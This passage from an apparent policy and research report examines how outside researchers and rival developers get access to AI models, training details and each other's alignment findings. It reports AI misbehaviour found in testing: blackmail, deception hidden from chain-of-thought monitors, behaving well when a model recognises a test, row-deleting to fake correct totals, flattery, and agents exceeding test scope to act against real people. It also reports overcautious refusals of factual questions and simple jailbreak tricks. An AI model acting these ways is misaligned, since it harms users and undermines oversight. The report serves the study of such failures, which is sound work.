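- Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly need the weights, because the services that offer either one usually limit it severely.
- Prompting, which means sending inputs and studying the outputs, works with any model.

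In the 137 papers that used closed models, researchers almost exclusively prompted the models. This result is quite informative because Miller and colleagues didn't choose those papers by how they used the models. But they included open-model papers only if the work needed weights, so the sample can't show how often researchers simply prompt an open model. Most of the papers also weren't about safety. The comparison shows what researchers would lose without open weights, but not how much alignment research would suffer.

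Companies could narrow the difference by letting customers see and change more of their models. Miller and colleagues think companies have little incentive to do so, because more access could expose valuable secrets.

### How often safety research needs a frontier model

A 2026 analysis of 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 is more directly about alignment. Its author took the works from three annual reviews of the field and used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate how far each one's main result depended on frontier models. The model could rate 477 of them. The table also gives the results for the quarter of works with the most citations per year.

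| Role of frontier models in the main result | All 477 works | 96 highly cited works |
|---|---|---|
| Not needed, because theory or weaker models were enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Helpful, but weaker models also showed the main result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Necessary | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Only 13 works needed a frontier model. One was OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about its safety rules. The paper relied on o1 before OpenAI released the model. The study that found blackmail in 16 models counts as one where frontier models were helpful but not necessary, because the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed in 79% of the main trials.

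The use of frontier models varied greatly by the kind of research. All 43 theoretical works did without them, as did 86.5% of the work on interpretability. Frontier models were most often necessary in research on controlling and monitoring AI systems, where 8.9% of works needed them. A plausible reason is that it is hard to test a safeguard against sabotage on a model that is not capable of sabotage.

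Among 330 works with enough information to tell, 64.2% used both open and closed models, as did 72.0% of the highly cited ones. Works that used only open models made up 25.8% of the total but 12.9% of the highly cited ones. Testing several kinds of model may make research more valuable, since a result from Qwen alone can be badly misleading. But frontier companies contributed to 36.3% of all the works and 52.0% of the highly cited ones, so their fame and larger budgets may explain some of the difference.

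The labels are not very reliable. The author checked ten by hand and agreed exactly with five. The other five were off by one level, and none of these involved the "necessary" category. In four of the five, the language model rated frontier models as more important than the author did, so the figure in the middle row of the table is probably too high. The low figure in the bottom row seems more reliable. When the author reran the labelling on 100 works with instructions that leaned one way or the other, between 0 and 5% fell in that row.

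A bigger problem is that the analysis covers only published work. It leaves out research that companies keep private, which is probably the most likely to need their best models. It also leaves out research that was never done. An academic who can't retrain Claude won't write a paper that requires it, so the existing papers are bound to seem not to need that access.

Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety research has to work with frontier models. The analysis is fairly good evidence against the strongest version of that claim, because outsiders evidently discover a great deal with weaker models. But learning by trial and error takes more than discovering a problem. Researchers could show with DeepSeek-R1 that models can blackmail people, but Anthropic still had to find out whether its own next model would do it and whether its fix had worked.

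### How far behind open-weight models are

If a failure appears only in very capable models, outside researchers who rely on open weights have to wait for an open model of similar ability. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this wait by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does much the same with its own index, which combines many tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of Epoch's index for cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The last two rows of the table come from *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings.

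| Measure | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability | Average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Short hacking tasks | Model from June 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long attacks on simulated networks | Model from June 2026 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
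| General ability of models that fit on consumer hardware | August 2025 | Up to a year | Epoch AI |

The gap varies partly by skill. Open models seem to be further behind closed ones in cybersecurity and image understanding than on general indexes, and the gap may also be wider on long tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but on the main simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best closed model for hacking either. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

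The gap also depends on the date, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The current leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Barry's estimate is from before that release and uses GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity index, compared with 171 for the best closed models, and some models' scores are based on only a few tests.

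Two indexes from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis, compare Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 differently. The index Raschka used, which is designed for comparisons over time, puts them level. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on the company's main index in October, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

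The estimated gap between open and closed models also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI gets four months by counting an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months.

All these figures may understate how far open models lag in practice. Developers of open models seem to train more heavily towards public tests, so their models do worse on tests they haven't seen. A comparison across 17 benchmarks earlier in 2026 put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, whose copies of open models sometimes perform slightly worse. Outsiders also can't measure the gap until a closed model is released,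 and by then its developer may have been studying it for months.

Researchers also disagree on whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed in cybersecurity, where it had been six to ten months for most of 2025. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

An open model can be only a few months behind the best closed models and still be much less capable. AISI's four-month estimate is based on GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026 and matched the best closed models of February on short tasks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually big advances in April. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict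 whether open models will make the same advances.

### How long outsiders really wait

Suppose a new failure first appears in a closed model on the day it goes on sale. An open model of similar ability arrives three to seven months later, and researchers need another three months to study the failure, so their findings arrive six to ten months after the closed model. If developers start a new cycle every six months, as in the earlier example, the findings come too late for the start of one or two cycles.

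In practice, outsiders often wait longer, because they can't easily use the biggest open models. Most of the models that Miller and colleagues covered have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and can run on one graphics processor or a small group of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At the common size of two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model that large would take up 6 terabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. Retraining a model takes several times more memory than running it, so few academic groups could retrain one that large.

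Jose and Stastny's experiment, published in September 2026, used Llama-3.3-70B, which had come out 21 months earlier, in December 2024. This delay was not a serious problem for them, because the failure they were studying also appears in older models. For a failure that needs today's best abilities, the relevant delay is the age of the strongest model that researchers can afford to retrain, which is likely to be much more than three months.

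### What a capability gap leaves out

Two models can get the same score after very different training. A closed developer may have used enormous amounts of reinforcement learning on private tasks, while an open developer reached the same level partly by distilling a stronger model. Many alignment failures come from the training process, so an open model that has caught up in ability may not have gone through the training that causes them. It may also have copied a bad behavior from the stronger model without the reinforcement learning that originally caused it. Researchers then can't use the open model to find out what was wrong with the grader that rewarded the behavior.

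Someone with the spreadsheet assistant's weights could discover that it deletes rows, and might find the internal activity responsible. But the weights don't contain the faulty grader used to train it, so an outsider would have to guess that the grader was the cause, build a similar one, and test whether a model trained with it also deletes rows.

Golechha and colleagues had to do something like this with Anthropic's coding tasks, and couldn't tell how much their results differed because of the models and how much because of the training. Methods borrowed in the other direction have the same problem. For example, one technique worked on small Qwen models but made no real difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

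Closed developers also have far more users to learn from. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. This could create new alignment failures, since users may reward flattery or confident mistakes. Outsiders would struggle to reproduce such failures without a popular product, and they couldn't tell from test scores that closed and open models had learned from different things.

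Capability scores don't measure behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out within days of each other but were at opposite ends of the *AM-Bench* results. An open model that is three months behind Claude in ability could be years behind it in behaviour, or could have failures that Claude never had. Before relying on an open model as a stand-in for a closed one, researchers should check that it shows the failure they want to study, ideally by running the same test on the closed model.

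Casper and colleagues argue that a science of open-weight safety needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. When reinforcement learning causes a failure, the training tasks and graders may be more useful to outsiders than another set of weights, because outsiders could use the tasks and graders to reproduce the failure in a model they already have. A closed developer could release a faulty grader and its tasks while keeping its model private, though competitors might still learn more about its training than it wants.

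## What closed developers publish, and what outsiders can test and when

A closed developer decides how much of its model outsiders can examine, when they can start, and what to tell them about its training. Outsiders can currently observe many failures in closed models, but they rarely get what they need to explain those failures.

### What each level of access reveals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a closed model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model text and read what it writes, though the developer may let them try versions that it doesn't sell. With grey-box access, they can also retrain the model on their own examples and see some of its internal activity. With white-box access, they can see and change all of that activity and use their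 own training methods. This is almost as good as having the weights, which can stay on the developer's computers.

Suppose outsiders are investigating the spreadsheet assistant that deletes rows. The table shows what each kind of access could tell them.

| What outsiders can use | Level | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The product on sale | Public | That it deletes rows, and how often |
| A version without filters or safety training | Black-box | Whether the product's safeguards hide worse behaviour |
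| The full chain of thought | Black-box | Whether it writes about forcing the totals to agree |
| Versions saved during training | Black-box | Whether the habit began before or during reinforcement learning |
| Retraining on their own examples | Grey-box | Whether examples of honest reporting stop the deletions |
| All internal activity, with any training method | White-box | Which activity causes the deletions, and whether a better grader would cure them |

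If outsiders can use only the product on sale, the learning cycle stops at diagnosis. Versions saved during training would help a lot. If they showed that the deletions began during reinforcement learning, the grader would be the most likely cause. But outsiders still couldn't examine the grader, because no level of access to the model reveals it.

Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model separately. Their most generous level includes the make-up of the training data, the safety filters and the developer's full test reports, but not the graders. The omission makes sense because they study dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons, which depend heavily on what a model has read. Someone studying an alignment failure would probably ask for the graders first.

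Checking a fix also depends on the developer. If outsiders suggest a fix and the next model leaves the rows alone, they can't tell whether the developer used their fix, used a different one, or trained the model on their test.

Checking becomes harder still when developers retire models. To see whether behaviour has improved, researchers should run the same test on the old and new models. If they have since improved the test and the old model is gone, they have only its scores on the old test. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend stable access to models that newer ones have replaced. This access would also let outsiders check whether a developer had reported only its best runs.

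### Who has which level

Most outside researchers study closed models through the commercial product. Some developers offer academics special access or free credits, but Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) describes the developers as gatekeepers who can favour research that suits their priorities or threatens their business less.

Terms of service can deter researchers too. Companies generally forbid users from trying to make a model produce harmful output. Safety testers often have to do this, and companies can suspend their accounts for it. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked developers for a "safe harbour", meaning a promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith.

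Evaluators who work with a developer before release get more access than other outsiders. The best known are METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming. The next table is based on the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which relies heavily on the companies' own survey answers.

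| Model | Outside testers | Deepest access reported | Longest access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI, Apollo | An early version | About 1 week |
| GPT-5 | Nine groups, including METR, Apollo, AISI and CAISI | A version without filters or safety training | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Filters switched off | 3 to 5 weeks |
| Grok 4 | Not named | A version without filters or safety training | Over 5 weeks |
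| GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government academy | A version without filters or safety training | Not given |

The Institute found no mention of outside testing before release for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Anyone can download Llama 4 and R1, so outsiders could at least examine those two after release.

Everything in the table is black-box access by Charnock and colleagues' definitions. Nine groups tested GPT-5, and none is reported to have had the access that Haseeb and Tahir needed to trace misbehaviour to particular attention heads. More testers would have found more of GPT-5's failures, but not many more of their causes.

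Government institutes sometimes get more information. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI and Anthropic gave models, documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards to AISI and CAISI in 2025. The purpose was to find weaknesses in the safeguards. Knowing how a filter works helps a tester explain why an attack gets past it, but would help less in explaining why a model blackmails people, because the cause probably lies in the model's training.

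### What a few weeks allow

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators can usually find only the obvious problems in one to three weeks. Evaluators can run public benchmarks, reuse their existing tests and try basic attacks, but they rarely have time to design a new test, adapt an old one to the model, or repeat a run that went wrong.

A few weeks are therefore enough to measure a known failure. A team that already had the 35 office scenarios from *AM-Bench* could run them hundreds of times on a new model and see whether sabotage had become more or less common. Finding a new kind of failure in that time depends mostly on luck, and finding its cause is nearly impossible. Even with the weights of every model they used, Golechha and colleagues published their attempt to reproduce Anthropic's reward-hacking result about four months after Anthropic published the original.

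Even a good score can be hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised them as tests. Charnock and colleagues think full transcripts of a developer's own tests could help evaluators tell whether this has happened. In practice, evaluators may get much less. When METR tested a model for OpenAI, for example, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings didn't contradict its own, which is useful but doesn't explain the findings.

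The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is long enough to write tests for a particular model and repeat them. But the developer may still be training the model, so evaluators could spend a month testing one that differs from the released version.

Early access gives outsiders only a short head start. AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before its release and nine weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. AISI therefore had nine weeks to report something that might influence Opus 4.5, while researchers who waited for the release of Sonnet 4.5 had eight. The extra week mattered much more for deciding whether to release Sonnet 4.5 than for learning how to train later models. Access to unusual versions of a model probably helps more with that learning than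 the head start does.

Developers' own staff start using models much earlier than outsiders do. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after broad internal use had begun, and the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* describes the same practice at OpenAI a year later.

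This gap is a problem for safety as well as for learning, because a model that staff already use to write code or run experiments could do harm before any outsider has tested it. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

### Early access for governments

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs US agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get a model before the public does, so the government could have access more than 30 days before public release.

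Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version's 30 days contain about 21 business days, which is close to the European standard, at least for developers that offer the full period.

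The order is about hacking, though, not alignment. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Testers might notice that a model deceives its users, but the order doesn't direct them to check for this. It also requires confidentiality. Agencies will share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a rival developer could easily never learn what the testers found.

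The administration still hadn't published the framework in October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

The UK had already had trouble getting American developers to share models with it. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the UK's AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a newspaper report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, and then withdrew the request in October.

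AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this lack of power among ten critical gaps in how the UK governs AI. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

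That last point matters for learning cycles, because a finding is of little use if the developer can ignore it. But a British law might not achieve much by itself. The committee notes that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese companies, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could perhaps make access a condition of selling AI in Britain, but if the US government renewed its request, companies would have to choose between the two governments. AISI says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

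### What developers disclose about training

Outsiders who can't examine a model's training have to rely on what the developer publishes about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information, giving one point for each item a company adequately disclosed. The items cover how the company built its main model, the model itself, and how people use it. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six.

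The average score was 40.7, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36.

The fall from 58 probably exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because Wan and colleagues changed many of the items and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI. But most companies that were in both editions also scored lower. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Some of this decline reflected a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much computing power it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

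The total score is only a rough guide to what other developers can learn, because it also covers matters such as energy use and data labelers' pay. In the detailed results, companies are most secretive about training data, computing power, and what happens once people use their models. They publish many test results but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so a good score on a published blackmail scenario may be weak evidence that a model is aligned.

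Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which contains Google's answers for the index, illustrates this secrecy. Google earned 5 of the 20 points for training data. It disclosed that it uses earlier Gemini models to generate training data and revises bad answers with a method loosely based on one of Anthropic's. But it wouldn't say how much data it used, in which languages, or whether any outside organisation had seen it. A competitor could learn the general approach from these answers but couldn't trace a particular failure to a particular batch of data.

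Even DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30 points. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that customers can get information when they care about it. But none of the three is a frontier developer, so they may also have fewer secrets that rivals would want.

In the Future of Life Institute's more recent index, from July 2026, a panel of experts graded nine companies. For information sharing and public messaging, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-, and the other six got a D+ or lower. These grades also reflect how companies lobby governments, so they aren't directly comparable with the transparency scores. The Institute notes that Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives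 before each conversation) and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI published only a specification. Outsiders can use these documents to recognise when a model departs from what its developer intended, but not to find out why.

### When outsiders can publish

Evaluators who test a model before its release usually sign a confidentiality agreement. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey found that those who tested unreleased models for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could publish their results only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them. OpenAI also makes the final decision on which of its evaluators' findings go into its system card, the document it publishes with a new model. Google DeepMind's own staff rated the severity of outside testers' findings and wrote the reports.

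Company review doesn't always keep findings from being published. METR published its full report on GPT-5, and OpenAI lets evaluators publish without approval if they test the released model. But readers can't tell which findings, if any, are missing from a report the company reviewed.

Companies can also hold back their own research. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. If developers treated alignment findings the same way, only 8 of rivals' lessons would arrive in time in the earlier two-year example, instead of 12. Many safety papers probably wouldn't count as strategic, but one that explained exactly how a training method went wrong might.

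### Why developers withhold so much, and the replies

The most obvious reason for secrecy is competition. Training methods are expensive to develop, and a rival can copy them cheaply. Even fairly limited access can reveal something about a model. Charnock and colleagues mention that evaluators who see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out details of its size and design.

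Google, by contrast, says it keeps details of its training data secret because they would help attackers. Someone who knew which websites Google used could plant harmful text on them. This is a reasonable argument against publishing a list of websites, but a much weaker one against sharing the list with a vetted evaluator in confidence. It also doesn't explain why Google won't reveal the total amount of data, and Google gave no reason for that.

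Misuse is a more serious worry. A version without safety training would help criminals as readily as researchers, and attackers could use a report on how to get past a model's safeguards. Evaluators can also lose control of a model by accident. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents used their internet access to act against real people during one of the institute's own hacking tests. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls and had resumed most of its work by October. A developer could fairly cite this incident as a reason not to share its most capable model.

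Most of the replies rely on safeguards that other industries already use. Evaluators can work through a service that never releases the weights, or on the developer's premises, with accounts that expire and logs of everything they do. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran workshops on closed models for *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), which matches types of access to their risks and to ways of reducing them. RUSI's summary, *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, adds that the access evaluators used to get is no longer adequate for advanced models.

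These safeguards take staff time and can delay a release, and Charnock and colleagues admit that some of the technical ones aren't yet efficient enough for large models. They still conclude that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies already agree to outside tests that no law requires.

Confidential access helps only the company whose model is being tested. If METR discovers under a confidentiality agreement that a certain kind of grader makes models hide their mistakes, the developer can fix its own grader while rivals keep using the same kind. Charnock and colleagues consider it a security risk that evaluators who work for several companies might carry know-how between them, but some of that leakage would help alignment. An agreement could keep a model's design and data secret but let evaluators tell other developers what went wrong and what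 fixed it.

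## How rival developers exchange safety findings

Rival developers can also tell each other directly what went wrong. They have tested each other's models, written papers together and hired each other's staff. Three of them plan a joint standards body. Governments have begun to require reports of serious incidents, but rivals rarely get to read them.

### The joint tests of 2025

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house alignment tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Anthropic wrote in its report that companies do much of their work on such tests internally and publish it late or never. A joint exercise lets a company learn what a rival's test finds in its model without waiting for the rival to publish the test.

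OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It tested how well the models resisted jailbreaks, handled conflicting instructions, avoided making up facts, and behaved when they had a reason to scheme. OpenAI ran each of the 13 scheming tasks 100 times. In one, the model had to fix software that couldn't be fixed, and OpenAI checked whether it falsely claimed success.

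Anthropic relied more on automation. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that agents built on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations, and that another agent carried out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Researchers also hand-wrote scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents.

Anthropic's most worrying finding was that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini would help simulated users plan terrorist attacks or develop biological weapons, often after little more than a direct request. The Claude models and o3 were much more resistant, and on most measures o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own Opus 4. Every model sometimes flattered users and even confirmed their delusions, and every model would attempt blackmail given a clear opportunity and a strong enough incentive.

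OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions when they couldn't look anything up. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but made up more answers. Claude was also vulnerable to a simple trick in which the user asks how people did something harmful in the past. The two companies' models performed almost the same on the scheming tasks, but o3 usually wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to lie, whereas Opus 4 often deceived without using words that suggested deception. That is useful for Anthropic to know if it relies on reading chains of thought to catch misbehaviour.

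In one test, the two best models failed in different ways. Each model had to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer, while the user tried to persuade it to do so. The best performers were o3 and Sonnet 4 with its reasoning switched off. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to outside authority, such as a "program director", but often gave in when the user claimed that the rules had just changed. o3 showed the opposite pattern. Each company had something to learn from how the other had trained its model, though neither could see the other's training.

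### How much of this was news

OpenAI reports that it was already working on most of the problems Anthropic found. It valued the findings as outside confirmation, and for covering some areas that it didn't emphasise in its own tests, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. A lot of overlap is plausible, given that all the models flattered and blackmailed, although a company has an obvious reason to say that it already knew about its models' faults.

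It is also hard to find anything that changed as a result. OpenAI's list of what it learned includes no change it made to a model because of Anthropic's tests. GPT-5, released earlier in August, did better on flattery, made-up facts and misuse, but OpenAI attributes this to its own work.

The set-up made some failures easier to find than others. Many of OpenAI's prompts came from attacks on particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI had designed nearly all its scheming tasks to catch its own smaller reasoning models. Such tests can easily miss faults that only Claude has. OpenAI's automatic grader also made more mistakes with Claude, because it often marked a polite redirection as a failure to refuse. After checking many of the errors by hand, OpenAI concluded that they explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 on its main jailbreak test.

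Anthropic had similar difficulties. It used Claude models to summarise and score most of the output, which could have biased the results. Most of its tests also ran in a way that didn't suit OpenAI's reasoning models, and some required the tester to write the start of the model's answer, which OpenAI's service doesn't allow. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the comparison.

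Both companies relaxed some external filters for the tests, but neither gave the other access to its models' internals. That restriction matters less here than it does for METR or Apollo, because a developer that learns about a failure from a rival has its own model's weights, training data and graders, and can carry out the rest of the learning cycle itself.

The exchange was reasonably fast. The results appeared 14 weeks after Opus 4 came out on 22 May and a month before Sonnet 4.5 did. A month is probably too short to change much of a model's training, though the companies may well have shared the results with each other before publishing them.

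A shared evaluator can spread findings even faster. The UK's AISI began a hacking evaluation on 25 July 2026, and on 3 August it told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the scope of the test 19 times. Two of these events involved an OpenAI model, and the other 17 involved another developer's models. OpenAI therefore learned within nine days that its own model and a rival's models had the same problem.

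### Why the companies haven't repeated the tests

Shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic revoked the access it had given OpenAI, following a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies nearly arranged another round in 2026. The agreement would have been legally binding and covered only models already on sale, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

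The companies then abandoned the deal, and the reason isn't public. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests several obstacles, including that a tester learns where a competitor's model breaks and could use the model's answers for distillation. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent distillation, but it might also have stopped the companies from regrading old transcripts with a better grader.

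Liability is another obstacle. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, there is a record that it knew about the danger. Elon Musk, who has proposed something similar to the abandoned deal, said the liability "would be enormous". This liability would give a company a strong reason to act on a warning, but also a reason to avoid being tested. Ehsan thinks voluntary testing is unstable because the first company to agree to it takes on this risk while the others don't. He expects that only a rule for every company would work, but warns that large companies that certify each other could make it harder for small ones to compete.

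He wrote the article for investors and doesn't claim to know what the lawyers discussed. The 2025 exercise is some evidence against his view, since the same two companies did it voluntarily. But they had less to lose then, because models were less capable and the public was less worried about them.

### Papers that rivals write together

Joint papers are slower but can reach every developer, including those that took no part. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a position paper arguing that reading a model's chain of thought is a useful way to catch bad intentions, but that careless training could easily stop this from working. They asked developers to measure how well such monitoring works on their models and to consider the results when deciding how to train them.

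A recommendation like this reveals no company's secrets, and other developers can follow it before they have had the problem themselves. Pachocki's case for not scoring a model's reasoning rests on the same idea. But a company that agrees with the paper can still train on the reasoning by accident, as Google disclosed in October 2026.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), by researchers from Apollo and OpenAI, describes a method for testing whom a model tries to please and reports the results for o3. The researchers gave models different beliefs about what their grader wanted and what other people wanted. They used versions of o3 saved at different stages of its training, which outsiders almost never get to use. Any developer can now use the method on its own models. But o3 had been on sale for 15 months when the paper came out, so a rival that needed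 the results for its next model would have waited a long time. The method may stay useful for longer than the findings about o3.

In December 2026, researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. Rivals can share a theory without sharing the tasks and graders it applies to, and each can test the theory's predictions privately. The paper is too new to have changed how anyone trains a model.

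*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed how to train an AI system on people's choices between pairs of its attempts. The major developers later used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which grew out of this work, to turn language models into assistants. This spread a useful technique across the industry, but it may also have spread the tendency to reward whatever looks good to people. A joint paper that everyone follows can therefore make models more alike in their failures as well as their strengths.

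### People who change employers

Some of the researchers who wrote the 2017 paper later took their experience to a competitor. Jan Leike, who worked on it at DeepMind, moved to OpenAI, where he helped lead alignment research, and then to Anthropic in 2024. Dario Amodei, another co-author, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

Researchers who change employers can pass on things that companies rarely publish, such as which experiments failed and which warning signs turned out to be harmless. Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell how much of the learning between chip makers came from engineers changing jobs, and that share is just as hard to measure in AI. Researchers' knowledge of their old employer's models also goes out of date quickly, so a new hire brings only one batch of lessons.

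California, where most of the American frontier developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Former employees must still protect trade secrets, which could include the details of a grader but probably not the general lesson that graders should check individual rows. Employees face stricter rules in Britain. In 2025, *Business Insider* reported that some Google DeepMind staff had agreements that could keep them from working for a competitor for up to a year. With a one-year delay, only 4 of the rivals' 12 lessons in the two-year example would arrive in time.

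### The Frontier Model Forum and a planned standards body

The main permanent channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. For example, if one company discovers a new way around its model's safeguards, it can warn the others before attackers try it on their models.

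The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how often members share information or whether they change anything in response. The three categories also fit attacks and misuse better than alignment. For example, a grader that makes a model hide its mistakes isn't clearly a vulnerability, a threat or a capability. The group didn't include xAI or any Chinese developer when the agreement was announced.

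Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing an AI safety standards body before Amodei publicly called in September 2026 for companies to coordinate on testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together.

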